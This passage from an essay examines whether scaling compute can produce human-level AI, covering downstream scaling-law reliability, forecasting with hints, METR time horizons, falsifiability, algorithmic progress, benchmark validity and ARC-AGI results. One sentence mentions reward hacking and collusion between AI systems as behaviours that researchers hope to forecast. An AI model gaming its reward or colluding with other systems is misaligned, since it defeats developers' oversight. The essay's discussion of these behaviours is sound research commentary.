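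*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to see whether scores rose in a straight line against a simple transformation of the loss. They did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, alternately rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to be useful, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

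Small choices could also change the answer. When the researchers measured loss on text from a collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. On a test of common sense, one research group's models produced a clean scaling law, while the scores of another group's models went up and down. The two groups had trained on some of the same text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer options.

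The 39% figure deserves some caution as a measure of downstream forecasting in general. The criterion is demanding, since a score that follows a perfectly regular S-shaped curve would not count as predictable. All 46 tasks come from one earlier study, and the model did not write its own answer in any of them. Lourie and colleagues say their conclusion holds "under current practice" and point out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, until people learned how.

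Part of the irregularity comes from the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on different mixtures of the same sources. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on several tests. An ordinary average loss mixes the few tokens that matter for a given ability with many that do not, so the researchers used a language model to give each token in a set of 550 examples its own weight. They adjusted the weights until the weighted loss matched the test scores of smaller models. When they used it to predict the scores of larger models from the same series, the typical squared error was around 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about three percentage points.

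Loss is a much better guide to capabilities when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments rely on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues confirmed this on a few easy tests. For a given set of data, then, loss may largely determine behaviour, although nobody has a formula for predicting one from the other. This suggests that the second premise reflects a gap in what people know about neural networks more than a fact about the networks themselves.

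### Forecasts from models that fail the test

On a hard test, every small model scores close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. For example, Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in a family on AIME, a mathematics competition. From the curve, they predicted that the model with 32 billion parameters would get nearly everything right, but it got only 12%. Several groups have tried to get more information out of failing models.

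One approach is to let the model try more than once. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) had models write out solutions to 128 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 128 from MATH, a harder one. They measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Even a weak model will sometimes solve a problem in 10,000 tries. Their models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and they tested how well they could predict the success rate of the model trained with the most compute from the results of those trained with less.

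Predictions from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts. Below that, the constants in the formula were not yet stable. The researchers also tried to predict success from the probability that a model gives to a worked solution. This relationship stayed stable even for models with about 100,000 times less compute, but it did not make the final predictions more accurate. To use it in advance, a forecaster would also need to know what probability the future model will give to the solution.

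Another approach is to train small models on the task itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) took models that could not yet do a task from a few examples in the prompt and finetuned them, or gave them extra training, on that task. The more examples the models were trained on, the weaker a model could be and still do the task. The researchers assumed that performance stays flat until the loss falls to a threshold, then improves in a straight line. They fitted a formula for how this threshold changes with the number of training examples, then extended it back to almost no examples to predict the loss at which a model could do the task without finetuning.

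In some cases they could tell whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability. That is a short range, since developers routinely make larger jumps in compute. But the result was early evidence that models that seem to lack an ability completely can still show traces of it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues went much further by giving small models hints. They could show a model the first part of a worked solution, or show it the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They could also let a stronger "teacher" model influence each word it wrote. As they increased the amount of help, scores rose smoothly, even for models that scored almost nothing without it. They then fitted a single S-shaped curve in which the score depends on the sum

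β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃

where *C* is the logarithm of compute and *H* is the amount of help. Because help and compute enter the same sum, a fixed amount of one makes up for a fixed amount of the other. The researchers can learn the shape of the curve from small models with a lot of help, then set *H* to zero to predict what a large model will do on its own.

Their main test used Delphi, a series of models that differ in scale but follow the same recipe. On GSM8K without help, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, while a model trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that 25.9% to within three points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across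 several families of models and three tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition, and the ordinary curve through the smaller models' scores did fail to predict it. But a different measurement on the same small models did predict it. An ability that can't be predicted from smaller models' scores may therefore still be predictable from other measurements.

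The result has limits. For the three-point forecast, the researchers needed a teacher model that could solve the problems, at least when given the worked solution. They also had to average over repeated training runs. When they used one run for each amount of compute, their average error across different sets of small models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi is also the only true series of its kind that they tested. The other families consisted of released models whose makers had trained them in several stages and may have varied more than size.

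### Other ways to forecast a score

Two more studies from 2026 report small errors, but neither predicts a much larger model from smaller ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how well the best models do for a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected scores from thousands of models and drew a curve that 98% of them should fall below. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on those released in the next.

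On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics, more new models than expected scored above the curve, because developers kept finding ways to get more from the same compute. Zhang and colleagues kept their main tests within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. They showed that the relationship between compute and the best available score can stay stable for months while recipes change, at least on some tests. They expect a new kind of recipe to show up as many models scoring above the curve.

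Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. It learned from 144 training runs, using the probabilities each model assigned to individual tokens as well as the model's past scores. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also about right, with 77.6% of results falling inside ranges that should have contained 80%.

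The predictor worked on architectures and tasks that were not in its training data. A developer can use it to stop a disappointing run early. It is weaker evidence for the scaling dispute, because the prediction comes after somebody has decided to build the model and paid for a fifth of the training.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, extrapolates the trend in models' performance on tasks, without relying on a theory or on loss. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them. For each model, they fit an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. They then plot leading models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling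 time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. The estimated doubling time depended heavily on the starting date, at about 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. METR then lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% in a correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Later estimates of the doubling time were longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave about four months.

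These differences soon become large. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches about 275 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every 196 days, it reaches about 58 hours, or a week and a half. Both lines come from the same table, and nothing in the method determines which starting date is right, though a theory of why horizons grow could.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, METR can tell only that its horizon is beyond the longest ones. Adding longer tasks is expensive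 because skilled people may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. The measure reached its ceiling because METR didn't have enough long tasks, which is not evidence that progress slowed.

The horizontal axis of METR's graph shows dates, not compute. Between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, developers spent more on training, found better algorithms and made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. Because the line combines all of these changes, it supports a forecast of what the industry will produce if it carries on as before, but gives little evidence of what a fixed training method would achieve with more compute. Even a breakthrough next year might not change the line's slope.

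### Known tests and unwritten ones

Like the smooth curves in the mirage dispute, all of these forecasts require a task that somebody has already described and can mark, which seriously limits their use for anticipating surprises. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will one day help developers deal with behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its makers wanted, or collusion between several AI systems. But nobody can prepare hints for behaviour that nobody has thought of. If models with the same data and the same loss behave alike, a developer who reaches a familiar loss with less compute should get a model that behaves like earlier ones, even in ways nobody has tested. This offers no reassurance about a model with a lower loss than any before it, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

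The restriction matters less in a dispute about human-level ability. Such a system would mostly have to do things people already do, so researchers can describe the tasks before any machine can perform them. They can collect worked solutions, time people doing the tasks and measure how small models respond to help. The second premise is therefore too strong for a large part of the dispute, although the best forecasts so far cover only school mathematics and similar tests.

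Some human abilities are much harder to turn into a test. Hassabis's standard includes inventing general relativity, and nobody can write an answer key for a theory that does not exist yet. Even for ordinary skills, van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to find problems that have a verified solution but that current models cannot solve. Long practical tasks are also expensive to run. The researchers estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking skills costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. To extend their method to such tasks, they would replay the first part of a successful attempt and let a weaker model finish it, but they have not yet tried this.

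## Whether either side's claim can be tested

People can settle a dispute by observation long before anyone can explain the result. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, some 180 years before chemists isolated vitamin C. Researchers could settle the scaling dispute in a similar way, but only if at least one side's claim rules out something they might one day observe.

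### The weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask whether the scaling hypothesis is falsifiable in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, which holds that a model's loss falls as a power law as compute grows, from a strong version, which holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They conclude that the weak version is falsifiable but uninteresting, while the strong version matters more but isn't falsifiable as it stands.

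The weak version can be refuted, since the power law would be wrong if loss stopped falling however much compute developers added. But refuting it is harder than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. The usual formula includes a floor on loss, so the curve should flatten eventually, and a critic has to show that it flattens too soon. Defenders can also attribute a bad result to poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in their small models until they had searched widely for good settings.

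Outsiders have also lacked the figures for leading models. In December 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. A series like this can show whether loss is still falling, but testing a power law also requires knowing how much compute went into each model.

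Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak version uninteresting because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. Believers in scaling usually connect the two through what the philosophers call the compression hypothesis. A model can't predict unseen text just by memorising its training text, so it has to find compact regularities, and the most compact account of a text may be a simulation of whatever produced it. For example, keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move in the record of a chess game.

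Some networks seem to form internal models of this kind, as OthelloGPT did. But hardly anyone has measured whether networks become simpler, in the sense relevant to the hypothesis, as their loss falls. Counting parameters doesn't answer the question, because even a formula with one parameter can be very flexible. For example, choosing the right ω in sin(ω*x*) can separate any number of suitably placed points into two groups in any way.

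But "uninteresting" is too harsh, because loss could matter even if the compression hypothesis is false. If models trained on the same data to the same loss behave alike, as some experiments suggest, a training recipe whose loss has stopped falling should also stop producing new abilities. A stall would then be serious evidence that breakthroughs are needed, while a continued fall in loss would be much weaker evidence that scaling is enough, since loss could keep falling without ever producing the abilities people want.

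The strong version is harder to test because it specifies neither an ability nor a scale. A new ability in a model ten times larger would count as a success for the hypothesis, but the lack of one wouldn't refute it, because the ability could still appear in the next model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe this as "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". They contrast it with cognitive science, where researchers such as James McClelland also say that abilities emerge from many simple units, but start from abilities that people plainly have and compete with rivals to explain them, so evidence can count against their explanations.

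This verdict depends on making unpredictability part of the hypothesis, which a believer in scaling need not do. They can expect scale to bring human-level ability through a series of predictable gains. OpenAI's registered forecast of GPT-4's programming scores was a claim about behaviour that the model's results could have proved wrong, and did on the easiest problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin allow for a testable version, since they reject the strong version only "in its current guise" and ask for predictions of exact abilities.

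They suggest scoring each ability in several ways, some smooth and some all-or-nothing, so that one choice of score can't create a jump. They also want researchers to preregister their work, which means publishing the tests, predictions and planned analysis before seeing any results. Preregistration would expose the most common gap in the scaling claim, which is that its supporters often name an ability, and sometimes a date, but rarely an amount of compute. The remaining remedy, better measures of what machines can do, is much harder to supply.

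### Success, failure and "not yet"

The scaling claim is that some amount of compute is enough to reach human-level AI with a specified method. Building one such system with that method would prove the claim, but failure at any finite scale would not refute it, because the next tenfold increase might work. The breakthrough claim is that no feasible amount of compute is enough, so a single success would refute it, while a long run of failures could only make it more probable. The breakthrough claim is therefore more scientific by Popper's standard of falsifiability, although the scaling side has trend data to support its view.

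A believer in scaling can make the claim testable by naming a limit, such as "This recipe will pass these tests with at most 10²⁸ operations." One failed training run could then count against the claim, though it might not refute it outright. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about the equipment and the conditions. A believer could blame the failure on the settings, the data or a software fault, and would sometimes be right.

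Failure can still change how confident a reasonable person should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that scaling a given recipe will suffice. If it does, they think the compute required is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six orders of magnitude (six successive tenfold increases). Developers then get through three of the six without success. If scaling suffices, there was a 50% chance of seeing no success by this point, and if it doesn't, the chance was 100%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that scaling suffices is now

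(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

The same calculation at each stage gives the following figures.

| Tenfold increases without success | Chance that scaling suffices | Chance that the next increase succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% |
| 3 | 43% | 14% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the last column rise through most of the table. Someone who is losing faith in scaling can therefore have more reason than before to expect the next increase to succeed, because fewer sizes remain at which scaling could work. An investor and a philosopher could draw different practical conclusions from the same failures without disagreeing about anything.

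The final row reaches zero only because the example assumed that no more than six orders of magnitude could be needed. If the person had spread the same 60% over twelve, six failures would leave them at 43%. The starting figure also matters. With the original range of six, someone who began at 90% would still be at 82% after three failures, while someone who began at 20% would be at 11%. Intuition therefore sets the starting figure but doesn't fully determine the later ones, which weakens the argument's fourth premise a little.

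This kind of evidence also arrives slowly. Training compute for leading models grows four- to sixfold a year, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about four to five years, and few training recipes stay the same for that long.

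### Rival views that expect the same results

Most evidence falls between outright success and outright failure, such as a model doing better than its predecessor on some test. Each side then has to estimate how likely that result was if its own view is right. Someone who thinks there is a 43% chance that scaling is enough is giving it odds of about 3 to 4. If a new result is twice as likely on the scaling claim as on the breakthrough claim, the odds double to 6 to 4, and the probability rises to 60%. If the result is equally likely on both claims, the odds don't change, however impressive the result is.

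The claims are hard to test because the two sides often predict the same thing. Sarma and colleagues call the sufficiency of scaling "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" and note that both sides expect scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can cope with truly unfamiliar tasks, cause and effect, and long problems that take many steps. Robust success would favour the scaling claim, while continued brittleness despite a huge increase in compute would favour the breakthrough claim. They admit that nobody has worked out how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from a clever recombination of familiar material.

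A written debate in 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, ran into the same obstacle. They were arguing about whether progress towards AGI would be sudden or gradual, a question close to the scaling dispute. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence has a core that evolution found quickly in humans, and that AI would leap ahead when it reached that core. Christiano thought there were many ways to improve AI and many people trying them, so small discoveries would add up to smooth progress.

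Yudkowsky and Christiano held very different views, but they agreed on nearly everything that would happen before the leap. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, concluded that the two could hardly make a bet that would be settled in time to be useful. Others replied that Yudkowsky's view did imply weaker predictions about earlier events. He thought technology tends to advance in jumps, so he was more willing than Christiano to expect a sudden change in the rate of progress in automated programming or competition mathematics.

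Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question that divided them, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Given the two forecasts, the result should shift the odds between their views by a factor of about two in Yudkowsky's favour. That is useful evidence, but it is little to get from such a long argument, and fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that the progress came in a leap.

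### How large a change counts as a breakthrough

Even a system that everyone accepted as human-level would not end the dispute if people disagreed about whether scaling or a breakthrough had produced it. Developers change something in the recipe for almost every model, but few people would call a new way of adjusting the learning rate a breakthrough. If any change, however small, made a recipe new, the scaling claim would hardly ever be tested.

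One way to measure a change is by how much compute it saves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) call this the compute-equivalent gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. An earlier estimate put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from.

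Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains from the components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including the one for the change from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

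They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The two designs follow power laws with different exponents, so the advantage grows with scale. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as *C* to the power −0.08 for one design and −0.10 for the other, the gain grows as *C* to the power 1 − 0.08/0.10, or 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute would then multiply the better design's advantage by about 1.6. (These exponents are only for illustration.)

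Gundlach and colleagues' curves, extended to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, imply a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers. The better balance between parameters and text that came with Chinchilla added a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The direction of the finding is more secure than the figure of 352, which is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure depends on the exponent for LSTMs, which few people have tried to tune at scale.

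The cases below are ordered roughly from continuing with existing methods to introducing new ones. The estimate for reinforcement learning comes from a separate analysis by Ho and Berg, which Gundlach and colleagues cite.

| Change | What changed in the recipe | Estimated gain | How people tend to class it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Very little apart from scale | Not applicable | Scaling |
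| A better balance of parameters and text | How developers divide the compute | 3.7 | Scaling done properly |
| New components inside the transformer | Details of the architecture | Under 2 for most | Engineering |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning | Objective, kind of data and procedure | About 10 | Disputed |
| LSTM to transformer | Architecture | 352 at 2023 scale | Breakthrough |
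| A model that keeps learning after training | Possibly everything | Unknown | New paradigm |

Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning is hard to classify as either scaling or a new breakthrough. The model writes out its working at length before it answers, and training favours working that leads to correct answers. The objective is no longer to predict the next word of a human text, and much of the data comes from the model itself, so this is a new training recipe by any strict definition. But the network can be the same transformer as before, reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and developers improve the results partly by spending more compute on it.

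If a model trained with both pre-training and reinforcement learning reached human level, a believer in scaling would credit scaling. A sceptic could answer that pre-training alone never got there and that reinforcement learning was the missing idea. Ho and Berg's estimate supports the believer. If reinforcement learning helped about as much as ten times more pre-training would have, developers could have afforded to scale up pre-training instead. But an average over many tests could hide tasks that no amount of pre-training would have made possible. The estimate also leaves out the far greater compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

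It would help to know when each claim was made. Anyone who said in 2022 that pre-training alone would not be enough could fairly count the success of a reasoning model in their favour. That success would not support the claim that human-level AI needed an idea nobody had yet had, because the idea behind reasoning models already existed.

Work on algorithmic progress suggests a deeper problem, that compute and ideas may not contribute to capability independently. Economists often treat capability as the product of training compute and the quality of the algorithms, *C* = *A* × *T*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits Gundlach and colleagues with showing "conclusively" that this formula is wrong, though their experiments were too small to be conclusive. As another explanation for the pattern, it suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large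 scale because they were scaling up at the time and had good reason to look for them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same issue with a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of compute. A new idea can raise the whole line, so that every developer gains equally, or make it steeper, so that those with the most compute gain most. The paper's estimates assume the first. If the second is closer to the truth, the benefit of the transformer depends on how much compute is used with it, so the capability of today's models can't be divided into one part due to the transformer and another due to the extra compute.

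Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might do worse than the standard one in small experiments but better in large ones. The breakthrough sceptics are waiting for could therefore already have been published and then abandoned after a disappointing trial, and only someone with a great deal of compute could find out.

Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to tell what produced a given result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its innovations in algorithms, data or hardware from spreading to the rest of the industry. If such a company announced a human-level system without explaining how it had trained it, outsiders would know that human-level AI was possible, but not whether scaling had been enough or a breakthrough had been needed.

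### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Both claims refer to a level of ability, so testing either one requires a way to measure ability. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so psychologists check whether different tests of the same trait give similar results and whether those results predict what people do outside the test.

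*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several reasons to doubt language models' benchmark scores. The model may have seen the questions in training, the answer key may contain errors, and a company may publish only its best results. In several studies, rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted the scores drastically, though different names would make no difference to a person who could do the sum.

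Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use IQ as their example. Commentators credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3 with one of 100. IQ scores are meaningful for humans because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others, which psychologists take as evidence of a general factor. Language models' results lacked the correlations found in people, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the models' scores effectively meaningless.

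They trace the problem to a missing account of what machine abilities are for. Apes evolved in groups where it helped to guess what others were thinking, so psychologists have a reason to expect different tests of this skill to agree. No such account exists for language models. This problem matters less for the scaling dispute than for psychology, because a claim that a system will do a programmer's job can be tested by giving it the job, whatever goes on inside the machine.

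Researchers can respond to unreliable benchmarks by combining many of them and extracting the abilities they have in common. Kearns examines two ways of doing this. Social scientists have applied the statistical models they use for human intelligence, while computer scientists have compressed the scores into a few numbers and used those to predict performance on new tasks. With both methods, the main "ability" found is a stand-in for the size of the model.

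If a measure of ability is really a measure of model size, it can't test the scaling claim, because it will show ability growing with size whether or not it does. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences ability and ability influences scores, with some allowance for error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method did. His data came from a public leaderboard of mostly modest models, so the approach still needs testing on leading ones.

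### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is the fullest recent attempt to build a valid test of general ability. François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that scaling up language models would produce general intelligence, designed the first version in 2019. He wanted puzzles that anyone could solve without special knowledge and that no program could solve from memory. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best AI systems solved only a few per cent of it. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90% on both the first version and ARC-AGI-2.

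ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games. The best first score among the leading models was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

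The scoring made that gap look wider than it was. On each level, the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players is divided by the number the player being scored took, and the result is squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. "Humans solve 100%" means only that someone solved every game, and OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

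That spring, ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below half a per cent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models identified what individual actions did but could not combine these observations into a working picture of the game. Opus 4.7 learned that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it should line up the bucket first. Models also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. These errors looked very much like the failing that sceptics had described for years, a lack of any model of how the world works.

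ARC Prize's founders had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, needing many more actions even when it solved a game. Alberto noted in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, about 20 times GPT-5.5's score three months earlier, and that if the trend continued, the best models would score nearly 100% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% later that month.

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions closer to those OpenAI recommends. In one run under the second set of conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The founders acknowledged that their prediction had failed. The crude extrapolation came much closer, but it was based on so few points that it could easily have been wrong, and it did not explain why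 scores were rising.

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what information it keeps between moves. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning.

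| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact and its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

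OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness could distort a score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training.

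Some of what looked like a missing ability was therefore due to settings. Hassabis has named memory among the problems that might need a new idea, but engineers made a lot of progress on one kind of memory, over a few hours of play, by keeping the model's notes instead of discarding them. This memory is limited, since nothing the model learned in one game changed its parameters.

A harness can also inflate a model's score. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The intelligence in that harness came largely from the people who built it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

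Believers in scaling can point out that a test built to expose the limits of these systems lasted about six months. They can also cite ARC Prize's finding that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems have no model of the world they are acting in, at least when that world is a small game.

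Sceptics can reply that the result is little evidence about scaling itself. ARC Prize published the price of each run but not the compute used to train Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these results how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new methods. The games are also small, with fixed rules and definite goals. The result refutes sceptics who said that no system descended from today's language models would learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, but it leaves open whether getting there took new ideas.

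ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The foundation had already said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It treats the test as something a general intelligence should pass, so a low score is evidence against a system, but a high score only removes that objection. The foundation is now considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and come up with open-ended innovations. Tests of those abilities may have no answer key and no human score for comparison.

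## What a theory of qualitative change would have to provide

A benchmark can only show what a system does once it is built. Predicting this beforehand requires a theory that connects scale with behaviour, and the argument's third premise is that no accepted theory does this for AI. Physics has theories of this kind. In 1942, physicists wanted to know whether they could start a nuclear chain reaction by piling up enough uranium and graphite, or whether no pile would be large enough. They worked out the answer from piles that were too small to sustain one.

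### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The ratio *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. After 1,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 0.004% of the original if *k* = 0.99 and grows to about 21,000 times the original if *k* = 1.01. A very small change in *k* can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing, even though each atom behaves the same way in both cases.

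Many neutrons never split an atom, because impurities absorb them or they escape through the surface. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recalls that nobody knew at first whether *k* could ever exceed 1. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so physicists distinguish the value of *k* for an endless lattice of uranium and graphite from the lower, effective value in a real pile. If *k* is the value for the endless lattice, a sphere can just sustain a reaction when its radius is

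*R* = π*L*/√(*k* − 1)

where *L*, about 26 cm in these materials, reflects how far a neutron gets before something absorbs it.

This formula would have settled the physicists' version of the scaling dispute. If *k* is above 1, a large enough sphere will work, which is the scaling claim. Otherwise no size will work and they need a different lattice, which is the breakthrough claim. The formula also gives the required radius, so the physicists could judge whether building the sphere was feasible. With *k* = 1.001, the sphere would need a radius of about 26 metres and hundreds of times as much material as they eventually used.

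They found *k* by experiment. The method appears in Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), a wartime report by the physicist who led the work, Enrico Fermi. His group built blocks of graphite and uranium about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres high, put a source of neutrons near the bottom, and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. The better a lattice was at replacing lost neutrons, the more slowly their number fell with height. If it falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every *b* centimetres, and the block's effective width is *a*, then

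*k* = 1 + *L*²(2π²/*a*² − 1/*b*²)

One block had an effective width of 256.9 cm. If *k* had been exactly 1, *b* would have been 57.8 cm. The group measured *b* as 64.5 cm, which gave a *k* of 1.039. The table shows their results for three lattices and the critical radius each implies.

| Lattice | *k* | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium oxide in ordinary graphite | 1.032 | 4.7 m |
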